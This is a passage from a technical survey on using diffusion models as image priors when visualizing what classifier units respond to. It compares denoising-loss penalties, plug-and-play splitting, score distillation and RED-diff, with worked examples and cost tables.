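If an image deviates by one standard deviation in both a broad pattern with s = 10 and a faint texture with s = 0.1, then at α = 0.01 the pattern adds 0.25 to the error and the texture adds 0.0001. At α = 0.9, the pattern adds 0.001 and the texture adds 0.08. The penalty is therefore most sensitive to features about as strong as the noise.

If the search uses all noise levels from the start, the low-noise terms shape the texture before the image has a layout. Changing the layout later would mean destroying that texture, which the same terms penalize. For handwritten digits, Graikos and colleagues also made the noise level oscillate as it fell, so that the search could still revise the overall shape after adding some detail.

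### The weight is part of the answer

In the one-dimensional example, the data have s = 1 and the activation is −5(x − 2)². The expected error is then α² + α(1 − α)x². At α = 0.5 the penalty is x²/4 plus a constant, only half of the correct x²/2. Minimizing

x²/4 + 5(x − 2)²

gives x = 20/10.5 ≈ 1.90 instead of 1.82. At α = 0.9 the same unweighted penalty gives 1.96.

The bound's weights correct this. With finely spaced noise levels and an even average over α, the weight is 1/(2α(1 − α)), which turns the penalty into x²/2 at every α. Real images have very different spreads in different directions, so no single noise level is enough and the penalty must use the weighted sum over all levels.

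With all weights set to 1, λ would have to shrink in proportion to α(1 − α) to keep the balance in this example, so it would approach zero at the end of the search. In the digit experiments, Graikos and colleagues similarly lowered the weight of the condition linearly from 0.01 to 0 over 1,000 steps. This schedule is the opposite of the one guidance needs, and they report that it was important for image quality.

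### Faces, and the noise the classifier leaves behind

The experiment closest to visualization used a diffusion model of 256-by-256-pixel faces and a separately trained ResNet-18 that recognizes attributes such as blond hair, a smile or a beard. The objective was the sum of the log-probabilities of the chosen attributes. The search took 200 steps, and the noise level fell from 1,000 to 200.

Graikos and colleagues had trouble finding a good λ for the faces, so they limited the classifier's gradient to half the length of the denoising loss's gradient. This keeps the classifier's gradient from dominating the updates, but the result no longer corresponds to a fixed trade-off between realism and activation, because the balance depends on the sizes of the two gradients during optimization.

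The images showed realistic faces with the requested attributes, but also visible noise, which Graikos and colleagues trace to the classifier's objective. The range of noise levels probably contributed. For speckle that no real image contains (s = 0), the penalty is αx²/(1 − α). If the classifier pulls in that direction with gradient g, the search settles at

x = λ g (1 − α) / (2α)

In Ho and colleagues' schedule, level 200 corresponds to α ≈ 0.66. Stopping there leaves about 50 times as much speckle as continuing to α = 0.99 with the same λ.

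To remove the speckle, Graikos and colleagues ran the sampler from level 200 without the classifier, which covered the noise levels that the search left out. They took the idea from a defence against adversarial examples, which uses a diffusion model to remove the changes that fool a classifier.

Some images still had faults. When the target was eyeglasses, one image had only the outline of a frame drawn on the face. Another had curved lines that the classifier labelled as wavy hair, and a third had a comical drawn-on moustache. In each case the classifier's gradient had produced a rough version of the feature, but the diffusion model didn't complete it. Contradictory targets, such as "not male" together with an attribute typical of men, usually produced only one of the two. When the targets were "blond" and "black hair", the hair looked mixed, but the classifier labelled it only as blond.

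Graikos and colleagues suggest that a better-trained classifier would help. That isn't an option for visualization, because the classifier is the object of study. A sketched outline may even be informative. If a few lines are enough for the classifier to detect eyeglasses, a picture of complete eyeglasses wouldn't show this.

### Checking what the clean-up removes

The clean-up does not use the classifier, so it may remove some of the activation that the search produced. Graikos and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a low noise level may leave the faults in place, while starting from a high one may erase the requested attributes. They judge the cleaned faces by eye.

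The clean-up can lower the activation even when nothing adversarial was present. In the one-dimensional example, the search result of 1.90 has an activation of −0.05. Adding noise at α = 0.66 and then sampling a clean value that could have produced the noisy one lowers the activation to −5.6 on average, because it pulls the value back toward the data. Most of the gain remains, since ordinary data average −25.

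A researcher can measure this for a real unit by recording its activation before and after several clean-ups with different noise. They should then apply the same clean-up to a few training photographs that strongly activate the unit. If the photographs keep most of their activation and the optimized image loses nearly all of its own, the search probably relied on adversarial detail. If both lose a similar share, the clean-up is too strong for this kind of feature. Either way, the published activation should be measured on the cleaned image, because that is the image people see.

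### Failure on ImageNet

*Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* tested the method on more varied images. It combined an ordinary ResNet-50 with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels, and ran the official code on random target classes with the settings from the face experiment.

The images were not realistic, and more optimization steps made no significant difference. Their FID was 358.2 and their inception score was 1.55, close to the minimum of 1, compared with 28.97 and 40.34 for ordinary samples from the same diffusion model.

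This test comes from a competing method's developers, who report changing only the number of steps, so better settings might have helped. But weak guidance alone can't explain so large a gap, because a classifier with no influence should have left ordinary images of the wrong class. The search evidently failed to reach realistic images at all. Running it with λ = 0 would show whether the classifier or the penalty was responsible.

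The penalty is a plausible cause. The face photographs all show a similar subject in a similar position, so different noise draws push the pixels in roughly the same direction. On ImageNet, one draw may push the pixels toward a dog and the next toward a boat, so the updates partly cancel. The image with the highest density may also be a poor picture. Graikos and colleagues noted this problem for faces, and Karczewski and colleagues found blank and cartoon-like images at high density.

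Some recent pixel searches still use simpler penalties. *SALVE* (2025), for example, visualizes features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network. It starts from random noise, penalizes large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at every step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimize an image code through a denoiser, but they don't use the denoiser's prediction error as a penalty.

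### Alternating between the classifier and the denoiser

If a clean-up removes some of the activation, one can raise the activation again and then repeat the clean-up. Splitting methods turn this alternation into an algorithm. They keep two copies of the image, x for the classifier and z for the prior, and maximize

λ a(x) + log p(z) − ‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)

The last term ties the copies together, more tightly as σ falls. Half-quadratic splitting alternates between them:

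- **Activation step:** hold z fixed and take a few gradient steps on x that raise λ a(x) − ‖x − z‖²/(2σ²).
- **Denoising step:** hold x fixed and choose the z that maximizes log p(z) − ‖x − z‖²/(2σ²).

*Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior* (2020) explains that the denoising step amounts to removing Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ from x, so one denoiser pass can replace it. Strictly, the formula's solution is the most probable clean image, while a diffusion model's denoiser estimates the average of the possible clean images. The algorithm uses the denoiser's output directly, so it needs no derivative of the denoiser.

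Park, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Priors as a Score-Based Method*, give the conversion for a pretrained diffusion model. Choose the noise level with α = 1/(1 + σ²), scale the image to match, and compute

D_σ(x) = x − σ ε_θ(√α x, t)

Splitting also sets the relative weight correctly when σ is small. By Tweedie's formula, the denoising step moves the image by about σ² ∇log p(x), and the activation step moves it by about σ² λ ∇a(x). Together they are one step of gradient ascent on log q(x). In the one-dimensional example, the alternation settles at

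x = 20 / (10 + 1/(1 + σ²))

which is 1.90 for σ = 1 and approaches the correct 1.82 as σ goes to zero.

A weakness is that the denoiser is designed for random noise, whereas the activation step adds a pattern chosen to affect the classifier. The denoiser might keep that pattern as if it were real texture. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that plug-and-play methods treat the error at each step as Gaussian noise even though it isn't. In the paper's signal-recovery tests, an algorithm that keeps the errors Gaussian performed better.

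### Splitting inside the sampler

DiffPIR, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Image Restoration*, adds noise back after each pair of steps. It starts from pure noise and follows the sampler's noise levels. At each level it computes x̂₀, adjusts it to fit the objective, works out the noise prediction ε̂ that would have led to the adjusted image x̃, and moves on:

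x′ = √α′ x̃ + √(1 − α′) (√(1 − ζ) ε̂ + √ζ z)

Here z is fresh noise, and ζ sets its share.

For image restoration, the adjustment often has an exact formula. For other objectives, Zhu and colleagues suggest a single gradient step, which for an activation would give

x̃ = x̂₀ + λ ((1 − α)/α) ∇a(x̂₀)

This is the guided step without the denoiser's derivative. With several gradient steps and ζ = 0, DiffPIR becomes the backward part of universal guidance, plus a penalty for moving far from x̂₀.

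Adding more fresh noise, by raising ζ, keeps more of each adjustment, so the classifier has more influence per step but also adds more speckle. A step from α = 0.50 to α′ = 0.55 keeps about 7% of the change with ζ = 0, as in universal guidance, 18% with ζ = 0.3, and 74% with ζ = 1. In restoration, Zhu and colleagues found that ζ close to 1 made images blurry, and that weighting the measurement too heavily amplified noise.

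The method is fast. On noisy, motion-blurred ImageNet photographs, it reached an FID of 124.6 with 100 denoiser passes, while the method of Chung and colleagues reached 184.5 with 1,000. But all the reported tasks (deblurring, enlarging and filling in missing regions) have linear measurements, so they don't test the gradient step on anything like a classifier.

Park and colleagues compared DiffPIR with plain splitting by deblurring 100 ImageNet photographs with the same diffusion model. Plain splitting came closer to the original pixel values (30.65 against 29.35 decibels, where higher is better), but DiffPIR was slightly closer on a measure of perceived similarity (0.190 against 0.206, where lower is better). Visualization has no original to recover, so these results give only a slight reason to prefer DiffPIR.

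### Which guarantees carry over

Most convergence proofs concern a simpler alternation, with one gradient step of size s and one denoiser pass at a fixed noise level:

x ← D_σ(x + s ∇a(x))

Xu and colleagues proved that with a perfect denoiser, this lowers a certain function at every step, and that the function's gradient goes to zero. The proof doesn't require a convex (bowl-shaped) objective, so a classifier's many peaks and valleys don't rule it out. Pritchard and Parhi (2025) showed in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* that after K steps, the smallest gradient so far is at most a constant divided by √K. Some older guarantees they list require a convex objective and don't carry over to a classifier.

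The two remaining conditions are that the objective has an upper limit and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, with s no larger than 1/L. A log-probability has an upper limit, but a raw activation may not. Many classifiers use units that switch on abruptly, so their gradients jump and no finite L exists. For smoother networks L may exist, but it is unknown and probably large.

A large L restricts the method in practice. For small σ, the effective weight λ of the activation is about s/σ², so the guarantee covers only λ up to about 1/(Lσ²). Giving a steep classifier a large weight within this limit requires a low noise level, where the denoiser mainly corrects fine detail and does little to create a coherent layout.

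The proofs also don't cover a falling noise level, because the function being minimized changes with σ. They don't cover the fresh noise in DiffPIR or in the method of Graikos and colleagues either. Even where the proofs apply, they guarantee only a point where the function is flat, which can be an image of scattered bell pepper fragments as well as an image of a whole pepper.

### Drawing samples by splitting

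*Principled Probabilistic Imaging using Diffusion Models as Plug-and-Play Priors* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces both maximizations with random draws, so that splitting produces samples instead of finding a peak. For a classifier, the activation step would use Langevin dynamics on λ a(x) − ‖x − z‖²/(2σ²). The denoising step treats x as a noisy image and runs the sampler from the matching noise level down to a clean image. This resembles the clean-up of Graikos and colleagues, but the algorithm repeats it throughout the search, so the next activation step can restore what the sampler removes.

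As σ goes to zero, the distribution of the images approaches the target. In the one-dimensional example, exact draws at σ = 0.1 give clean values with mean 1.80 and standard deviation 0.31, compared with the correct 1.82 and 0.30. Wu and colleagues prove a form of convergence for a fixed σ. They assume that the step for the objective is exact, but with a nonlinear objective, a finite number of Langevin steps only approximates it. They list the resulting error as a gap in the theory. In practice they lower σ gradually, which speeds up the search and keeps it from getting stuck.

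Their hardest benchmark was to recover a face from only the strengths of its Fourier waves. A face and the same face upside down fit such data equally well. When the best of four runs was kept for each image, their method reached up to 31.1 decibels, compared with 23.6 for the method of Chung and colleagues. Of 100 runs on one image, 90 gave a good reconstruction, some upright and some upside down. A unit that responds to two unrelated things poses a similar problem, but a trained classifier also has adversarial directions, which the Fourier measurement, a known formula, lacks. Langevin steps on a classifier could therefore still fill x with speckle, which the sampler would have to remove in every round.

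## Score distillation as a cheaper penalty

A pixel search with the full denoising loss backpropagates through the denoiser at every step. Score distillation omits that backward pass. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced score distillation to make 3D objects from text. It stored a 3D scene in the weights of a small network. At each step, it rendered the scene from a random camera position, added noise to the picture, and used a text-to-image diffusion model to determine how the picture should change.

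DreamFusion reports that the full denoising loss, which was tried first, didn't produce realistic images even when the variable being optimized was a plain array of pixels. The paper notes that Graikos and colleagues made this loss work with a carefully chosen schedule of noise levels, but reports that such schedules were hard to tune.

### Striking out the denoiser's derivative

With x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε as before, the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖² has the gradient

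2√α (∂ε_θ/∂x_t)ᵀ (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)

with respect to the image x. The factor √α comes from the noising formula. Poole and colleagues delete the derivative in the middle and replace the 2 with a weight w that may depend on the noise level:

√α w (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)

(They also absorb √α into w.) Computing this takes one forward pass through the denoiser and no backward pass.

Dropping the derivative would do harm in a guided step, because the derivative filters the classifier's gradient. In a pixel search, the derivative affects only the penalty, where it can be unhelpful. For Gaussian data with standard deviation s in some direction, the derivative is √(1 − α)/(αs² + 1 − α). At α = 0.99 this is about 5 for a faint texture with s = 0.1 and 0.001 for a broad pattern with s = 10, so it changes their relative weight by a factor of about 5,000. Poole and colleagues likewise call the derivative poorly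 conditioned at low noise.

### What the shortened update minimizes

Deleting a factor from a gradient often leaves something that isn't the gradient of any function. Here the result still is one, on average. Adding noise to x gives a Gaussian distribution r_t, centred at √α x with variance 1 − α. Its divergence from the noised prior p_t is

KL(r_t‖p_t) = E[log r_t(x_t)] − E[log p_t(x_t)]

The first term doesn't depend on x, because moving a Gaussian doesn't change its shape. For the second, the denoiser's output gives the gradient of log p_t, so

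∇KL(r_t‖p_t) = √(α/(1 − α)) E[ε_θ(x_t, t)]

The noise ε averages to zero, so subtracting it inside the expectation does not change its value. Multiplying by w√(1 − α) then gives the average score distillation update. The search therefore minimizes a weighted divergence between the noised image and the noised prior.

Subtracting ε is meant to make individual updates less random. Poole and colleagues found that it sped up the optimization and could improve the results. However, *ACEdit* (2026), a method for editing an image repeatedly, cites work that attributes high variance to the subtracted noise.

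The one-dimensional example suggests how both can be right. With standard normal data, the random part of the denoiser's output has a standard deviation of 1 − α before the subtraction and α after it. The subtraction therefore reduces the standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.1 at α = 0.1, but raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 at α = 0.9. For a faint texture with s = 0.1, the subtraction still reduces it at α = 0.9, from 0.92 to 0.08. So at low noise, the subtraction makes the fine detail less random but the broad content more random.

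### Adding the activation

For activation maximization in pixels, one step goes like this:

1. Choose a noise level, draw ε and compute x_t.
2. Run the denoiser forward on x_t.
3. Run the classifier on the clean x and backpropagate to get ∇a(x).
4. Update the image:

x ← x − η [√α w (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε) − λ ∇a(x)]

A latent diffusion model offers a choice of variable. If the search changes the code u, the classifier's gradient has to pass back through the decoder D. With J_D as the decoder's derivative, the update is

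u ← u − η [√α w (ε_θ(u_t, t) − ε) − λ J_Dᵀ ∇a(D(u))]

If the search changes the pixels, the penalty has to pass back through the encoder instead. With J_E as the encoder's derivative and u_t as the noised code of x,

x ← x − η [√α w J_Eᵀ (ε_θ(u_t, t) − ε) − λ ∇a(x)]

Searching over the pixels looks riskier for a classifier, which may respond to pixel patterns that the encoder discards. The penalty depends only on the code, so these patterns do not increase it. *PixSDS* (2026) studies a related fault in text-to-3D work, where score distillation through a latent model leaves structured artifacts in the pixels although the code stays clean. It lists clipping the gradients of individual pixels as one earlier remedy. Searching over the code avoids this problem, but Farid and colleagues' failed search suggests that a decoder alone does little to prevent adversarial changes.

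### The balance point and its weight

In the one-dimensional example, the ideal denoiser returns √(1 − α) x_t, so the average penalty gradient is w α√(1 − α) x. At α = 0.5 with w = 1, this is 0.354x. The activation pulls with 10(2 − x), and the two balance at

x = 20/10.354 ≈ 1.93

The correct answer is 1.82, and the unweighted full loss gave 1.90. To restore 1.82, the penalty's pull has to equal x, which requires

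w = 1/(α√(1 − α))

or 2.83 at α = 0.5.

With real images, this weight is exact only as the noise approaches zero, where α approaches 1. In a direction with standard deviation s, the correct pull is x/s², but the weighted update gives x/(αs² + 1 − α). At α = 0.5, a broad pattern with s = 10 gets about twice the correct pull, and a faint texture with s = 0.1 gets about a fiftieth of it.

But the updates also become very random at low noise levels. At α = 0.99, the random part of a single update in the one-dimensional example has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with an average pull of 1.82. The search would need tiny steps or an average over many noise draws. Poole and colleagues avoided the problem by setting w to 1 − α, which shrinks at low noise, and by skipping the most extreme noise levels. A constant weight worked about as well for them, but they had no classifier, so they didn't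 need the low noise levels to remove its speckle.

### Smooth, saturated and alike

Poole and colleagues say that score distillation often makes images smoother, more saturated and less varied than an ordinary sampler does.

The smoothness and the lack of variety both follow from the high noise levels. In the earlier example with two groups of data, around −1 and 1, the noised density has a single hump when α is below about 0.5. The penalty is then lowest at x = 0, midway between the groups, where there are almost no data. For images, this midpoint corresponds to a blend of the alternatives. Searches from different starting points move toward the same blend, and some of that similarity may remain when the noise falls. Poole and colleagues explain in much the same way why different random seeds produced similar objects. They add that minimizing this kind of divergence tends to find a peak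 rather than cover the whole distribution.

The saturation comes from exaggerating the text prompt's effect, the usual cure for the blur. Image samplers typically use a guidance weight of 5 to 30, and *DreamFusion* uses 100. In *ProlificDreamer*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested weights of 7.5 and 100 by optimizing pixels directly instead of a 3D scene, with prompts such as "horse" and "hamburger". Score distillation gave poor pictures at both weights, while an ordinary sampler gave realistic ones at 7.5. Saturation may be worse in a pixel search than in *DreamFusion*, because unrestricted pixel values can leave the valid range and the 3D network's colours can't.

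Dependence on a strong prompt is a serious obstacle to visualizing internal units, because nobody knows what prompt to write for such a unit, and a prompt with a weight of 100 would largely determine the picture anyway. The classifier's gradient would have to replace the prompt's guidance. But that guidance comes from a denoiser trained on noisy images, so it resembles guidance from a noise-trained classifier. Strengthening an ordinary classifier's gradient as much would probably produce speckle before it produced a sharp picture.

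### A second denoiser in place of the noise

Wang and colleagues propose variational score distillation, which replaces the sampled noise with the prediction of a second denoiser, ε_φ:

√α w (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_φ(x_t, t))

The second denoiser is usually a copy of the first with a small set of trainable corrections. It is trained during the search on the images produced so far. When noisy versions of these images have the same distribution as noisy versions of real ones, the two denoisers make the same predictions and the updates stop.

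Ordinary score distillation is the special case of the new method with a single image x. An ideal denoiser trained only on x would return exactly ε, because every x_t comes from x. With one image, the new method can therefore differ from ordinary score distillation only because its second denoiser is not ideal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imperfect network generalizes better and can use the prompt. This explanation is rather loose, but the method evidently works, since the pictures in their pixel test were realistic at a guidance weight of 7.5. They used one 3D scene in most comparisons and never more than four, because of the computation required.

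With many images and an added activation term, the method would minimize KL(r‖p) − λ E_r[a(x)] at low noise, whose minimizer is the target q. It could therefore draw samples instead of finding a peak. In the one-dimensional example, this works only when α is above 10/11 ≈ 0.91. At α = 0.99, the images have a standard deviation of 0.29, close to the correct 0.30. At higher noise, they all collapse onto 1.82, because the added noise hides their spread and the penalty becomes too weak to keep them apart. Wang and colleagues prove that every noise level has the same optimum, but their proof covers only the prior and doesn't hold once an activation is added.

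### Subtracting a baseline

*Stable Score Distillation* (2025) describes another remedy, the delta denoising score, which comes from image editing. It computes one score distillation update for the edited image and one for the original, then subtracts the second from the first. The idea is that both updates have the same bias, so the subtraction removes it. If both use the same noise, ε cancels as well.

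For a classifier unit, one could start from a photograph x̂ and use ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x̂_t, t) as the penalty's direction. In the one-dimensional example, this removes the randomness, but the penalty then pulls toward x̂ instead of toward the data. A search that starts from x̂ = 1 and uses the weight derived above ends at 21/11 ≈ 1.91 rather than 1.82. The method may therefore suit changing a unit's activation in a given photograph, but it is poorly suited to finding out from scratch what the unit responds to.

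### Recovering the noise by inversion

Lukoianov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2024), in *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM*, trace the blur to the fresh noise in every update. They rewrite DDIM as a process on the predicted clean image. Let x′ be the image at the next noise level, α′, and let σ′ = √((1 − α′)/α′). One DDIM step then changes x̂₀ to

x̂₀ − σ′ (ε_θ(x′, t′) − ε_θ(x_t, t))

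This has the form of a score distillation update, with the previous noise prediction in place of ε. Score distillation therefore behaves like DDIM with new random noise at every step, so successive updates can move the image toward different pictures.

In 3D there is no previous prediction to reuse, because the camera moves and the scene changes between renderings. Lukoianov and colleagues instead run DDIM backward from the rendered picture, in at most ten steps, to find noise that fits it. They also lower the noise level steadily. They compared the methods on 43 text prompts:

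| Method | Updates | CLIP score for matching the prompt | Failed runs | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distillation | 10,000 | 29.8 | 18.6% | 66 min | 6.2 GB |
| Variational score distillation | 25,000 | 33.3 | 23.2% | 334 min | 47.9 GB |
| Inversion-based noise | 10,000 | 33.5 | 4.7% | 119 min | 39.2 GB |

A failed run either ran out of memory or produced an empty scene. The failure rates are based on few cases, two of 43 prompts (4.7%) and eight of 43 (18.6%). The time and memory figures include 3D rendering, whose resolution Lukoianov and colleagues raised from 64 to 512 pixels for their own method, so they are little help in estimating the time and memory a pixel search would need.

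A pixel search doesn't need the inversion because it can store the previous noise prediction. Lukoianov and colleagues point out that the updates then match DDIM exactly. For visualization, though, this change turns the method into a form of guidance. Adding c∇a(x̂₀) to the clean image before mixing the stored noise back in gives the simplest version of He and colleagues' manifold-preserving guidance, which did poorly on ImageNet classes in Ye and colleagues' benchmark.

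The penalty also disappears if the noise is exactly what the denoiser would predict, because ε_θ minus the noise is then zero at that noise level, however unrealistic the image is. There is no longer a balance point, and the image becomes more realistic only because the noise level falls.

### RED-diff

*A Variational Perspective on Solving Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Mardani, Song and colleagues, 2023) derives nearly the same update for image restoration. Its method, RED-diff, looks for a narrow Gaussian close to the distribution of clean images that fit a measurement. The resulting update also contains a multiple of ε_θ − ε and no denoiser derivative.

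RED-diff differs mainly in its weights. The signal-to-noise ratio of x_t is √(α/(1 − α)), and the method weights each noise level by the inverse of this ratio. Because

x − x̂₀ = √((1 − α)/α) (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)

the penalty's gradient becomes ρ(x − x̂₀), with a constant ρ. Each step pulls the image toward the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image, which makes ρ easier to interpret than w.

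For an activation, a constant ρ would be too weak at the end of the search. In the one-dimensional example, the average pull is ρ(1 − α)x. With ρ = 1, the balance point is 1.90 at α = 0.5 but almost 2 at α = 0.99, which is where it would be without a prior. Dividing ρ by 1 − α would correct this and give the same weight as before.

Several of Mardani and colleagues' experiments are useful for anyone adapting the method:

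- Going from high noise to low worked much better than choosing noise levels at random. Using 25 levels at once smeared the texture.
- When they gave the denoiser the image without added noise, the search stayed stuck near its starting point. *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2023), which derives a similar update for 3D from the chain rule, also adds noise first, because a clean rendering is unlike the denoiser's training data.
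- For filling in missing regions, 100 steps gave slightly more realistic images than 1,000, while 1,000 came closer to the original pixels.

On that task, a RED-diff step took 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 0.23 for Chung and colleagues' method, which differentiates the denoiser. RED-diff also fitted twice as many images into memory. ResNet50 recognized 72.0% of the images it restored, against 58.2% for Chung's method. But RED-diff did worse at enlarging small images, where ResNet50 recognized 66.7% of its results and 71.5% of Chung's.

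The test most similar to using a classifier is a deblurring task in which a trained network produces the blur, so the objective's gradient has to pass through that network. RED-diff scored 45.0 decibels. Chung's method scored 6.4, an outright failure that Mardani and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to step size and starting point. The task still differs from visualizing a classifier's activation, because the blurred photograph specifies nearly the whole picture, while an activation is a single number that very different pictures can share.

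RED-diff is still in use. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) includes it, with noise levels that fall from the highest to zero, and *Principled Design of Diffusion-based Optimizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) builds on its objective. Both papers are about recovering an image from measurements.

### What to expect with a classifier unit

No published work seems to use score distillation to visualize a classifier's units. Variational score distillation and inversion-based noise come from text-to-3D work, with small checks on ordinary images, the delta score comes from editing, and RED-diff comes from restoration. Most newer work has other aims. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), researchers now also use score distillation to train one-step and few-step image generators. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*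 (2026) addresses the randomness of the updates. Methods that visualize classifier units, such as *DEXTER* and DiffExplainer, search for a prompt instead, and Pennisi and colleagues note that this makes a separate realism penalty unnecessary.

One version of an older method, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses much the same idea as score distillation with a classifier. They searched over a generator's input code and learned the prior over codes with a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from a code. The difference between the network's output and its input points toward more probable codes, and they added this difference to the activation's gradient. However, the generator already kept the images fairly realistic, and a pixel search has nothing comparable.

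The main risk is leftover speckle. Graikos and colleagues saw visible noise from the classifier even with the full loss. For speckle that no real image contains, the shortened penalty with w = 1 produces a correction √(1 − α)/2 times as strong as the full loss does, which is a twentieth at α = 0.99. The weight 1/(α√(1 − α)) raises this to about half, but also makes the updates very random, as described above. A final clean-up by the sampler, like the one Graikos and colleagues used, would therefore probably be necessary.

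Their face experiment would also be a good test of the shortcut. Running it with the same diffusion model and attribute classifier, once with the denoiser's derivative and once without, would show how much skipping the backward pass through the denoiser reduces image quality.

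## Cost and side-by-side tests of the methods

Published run times are hard to compare because they were measured on different graphics cards and at different image sizes, and some are averages over a batch. Counting network evaluations avoids most of these problems, since the denoiser usually accounts for most of the computation.

### Counting the passes

The table gives the evaluations needed for one finished image, under these assumptions:

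- The sampler takes 50 steps unless the method's own settings differ, and searches over the starting noise make 50 updates.
- Each step takes one denoiser pass, except in DOODL, whose sampler needs two, and in DiG-IN, which runs the denoiser with both the prompt and the empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance would double the denoiser passes of the other methods too.
- Every classifier pass comes with a backward pass through the classifier.
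- The last column counts the denoiser passes whose intermediate results have to be in memory at the same time.

| Method | Settings | Denoiser, forward | Denoiser, backward | Classifier | Passes in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | 50 steps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step guidance | 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Manifold-preserving guidance, simplest version | 50 steps | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
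| FreeDoM | 10 repeats at 20 of 50 steps | 230 | 230 | 230 | 1 |
| Universal guidance | 10 repeats, m inner steps | 500 | 500 | 500 + 500m | 1 |
| Noise search with checkpointing | 50 updates | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 |
| DOODL | 50 updates, 16 crops of each of two images | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,600 | 1 |
| DiG-IN | 25 steps, 15 updates, 16 crops | 1,500 | 750 | 240 | 1 or 2 |
| ReNO | one-step model, 50 updates | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
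| Pixel search with the denoising loss | 200 updates | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Score distillation | 1,000 updates | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The DiG-IN row is based on the 25 sampling steps and 15 updates in Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), which make 25 × 15 = 375 steps. Each step runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, for 750 forward passes. Checkpointing repeats these during the backward calculation, bringing the total to 1,500 forward and 750 backward passes. The classifier evaluates 16 crops in each update, or 240 in total. If the final picture needs one more run after the last update, that adds 50 forward passes, which the table leaves out. Changing a photograph uses 20 steps and 20 updates, which takes 1,600 forward and 800 backward passes.

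With fixed weights, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. By that measure, DiG-IN's search costs 2,250 passes. A single guided run with the same 25 steps and both prompts costs 100, so one DiG-IN picture takes as much computation as about 22 guided ones. One DOODL picture takes as much as 150. (Backward passes can be slower in practice. In the restoration tests of RED-diff, a step that differentiated the denoiser took more than four times as long as one that didn't.)

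For single units, DiG-IN's preparation can take nearly as much computation as its search. The method generates eight pictures for every object that CogAgent lists, so five objects at 25 steps per picture require 40 sampler runs and 2,000 forward passes. The clean-up after a pixel search adds 200 forward passes if the sampler visits each of the last 200 noise levels.

ReNO's row is the same as that of one-step guidance, because its distilled model has only one step to differentiate.

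The memory for one pass depends on the model. Pan and colleagues found that storing a second pass took about 13 GB more, but none of the methods in the table has to store the whole chain. A method with a zero in the last column still needs memory for gradients, because it has to store the classifier's intermediate results, and the decoder's too if the search runs on compressed codes.

### Measured times

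A few papers time two methods on the same task. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) used networks that predict neurons' responses to search for pictures that excite neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They timed one-step guidance and an ordinary pixel search on the same consumer graphics card. The table compares their figures with others.

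| Method and task | Time per image | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search without a generator, model neuron | 219 s | Pierzchlewicz and colleagues |
| One-step guidance, model neuron | 46 s | Pierzchlewicz and colleagues |
| One-step guidance with a moving average, 256-pixel faces | 14 s, averaged over 1,024 images | Vaeth and colleagues |
| Universal guidance, 512-pixel image | 40 min | Yu and colleagues |
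| FreeDoM, 512-pixel image | 84 s | Yu and colleagues |
| DOODL, matching a text | 20 min | Eyring and colleagues |
| ReNO, matching a text | 10 s | Eyring and colleagues |
| VITAL, class image | 40 s | Görgün and colleagues |

Adding a diffusion model made the neuron search nearly five times faster because the search took fewer steps. The pixel search took 1,000 steps at 0.22 seconds each, while the guided sampler took 50 or 100, depending on the network. Each guided step was therefore slower, and a pixel search stopped after 210 steps would have taken as long as the guided one. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried other settings for the pixel search and found no major differences, but the speed-up still depends on how many steps one thinks the pixel search needs.

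These differences matter most when visualizing a whole layer. Visualizing 2,048 units takes 26 hours at 46 seconds each, or four weeks at 20 minutes each. An earlier study of the same neurons used about 1.25 years of graphics-card time on pixel searches, and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues estimate that guidance would have needed about 0.25 years.

### Guiding the steps or searching the noise

The most direct test of two ways of coupling is Wallace and colleagues' comparison of DOODL with one-step guidance, because both methods used Stable Diffusion. The table gives the changes in per-class FID from their experiment with rare classes, where negative values are improvements:

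| Method | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | −3.2% | −5.3% | −0.4% |
| One-step guidance | +6.1% | +0.27% | +13.7% |

DOODL's gains are small, and for aircraft the change is close to zero. Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft models differ mainly in subtle structure and give the search few textures to use. They used only four seeds. FID compares the means and covariances of thousands of features, and four pictures are far too few to estimate those for a class. Averaging over many classes helps, but changes of a few per cent without error bars are still weak evidence.

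The table shows that one-step guidance made the results worse at the strength tested, but a weaker setting might not have. At zero strength, the pictures would be those of unguided Stable Diffusion and the change would be 0% in every column, which is better than all three reported values. The table doesn't show whether any setting would have improved the results.

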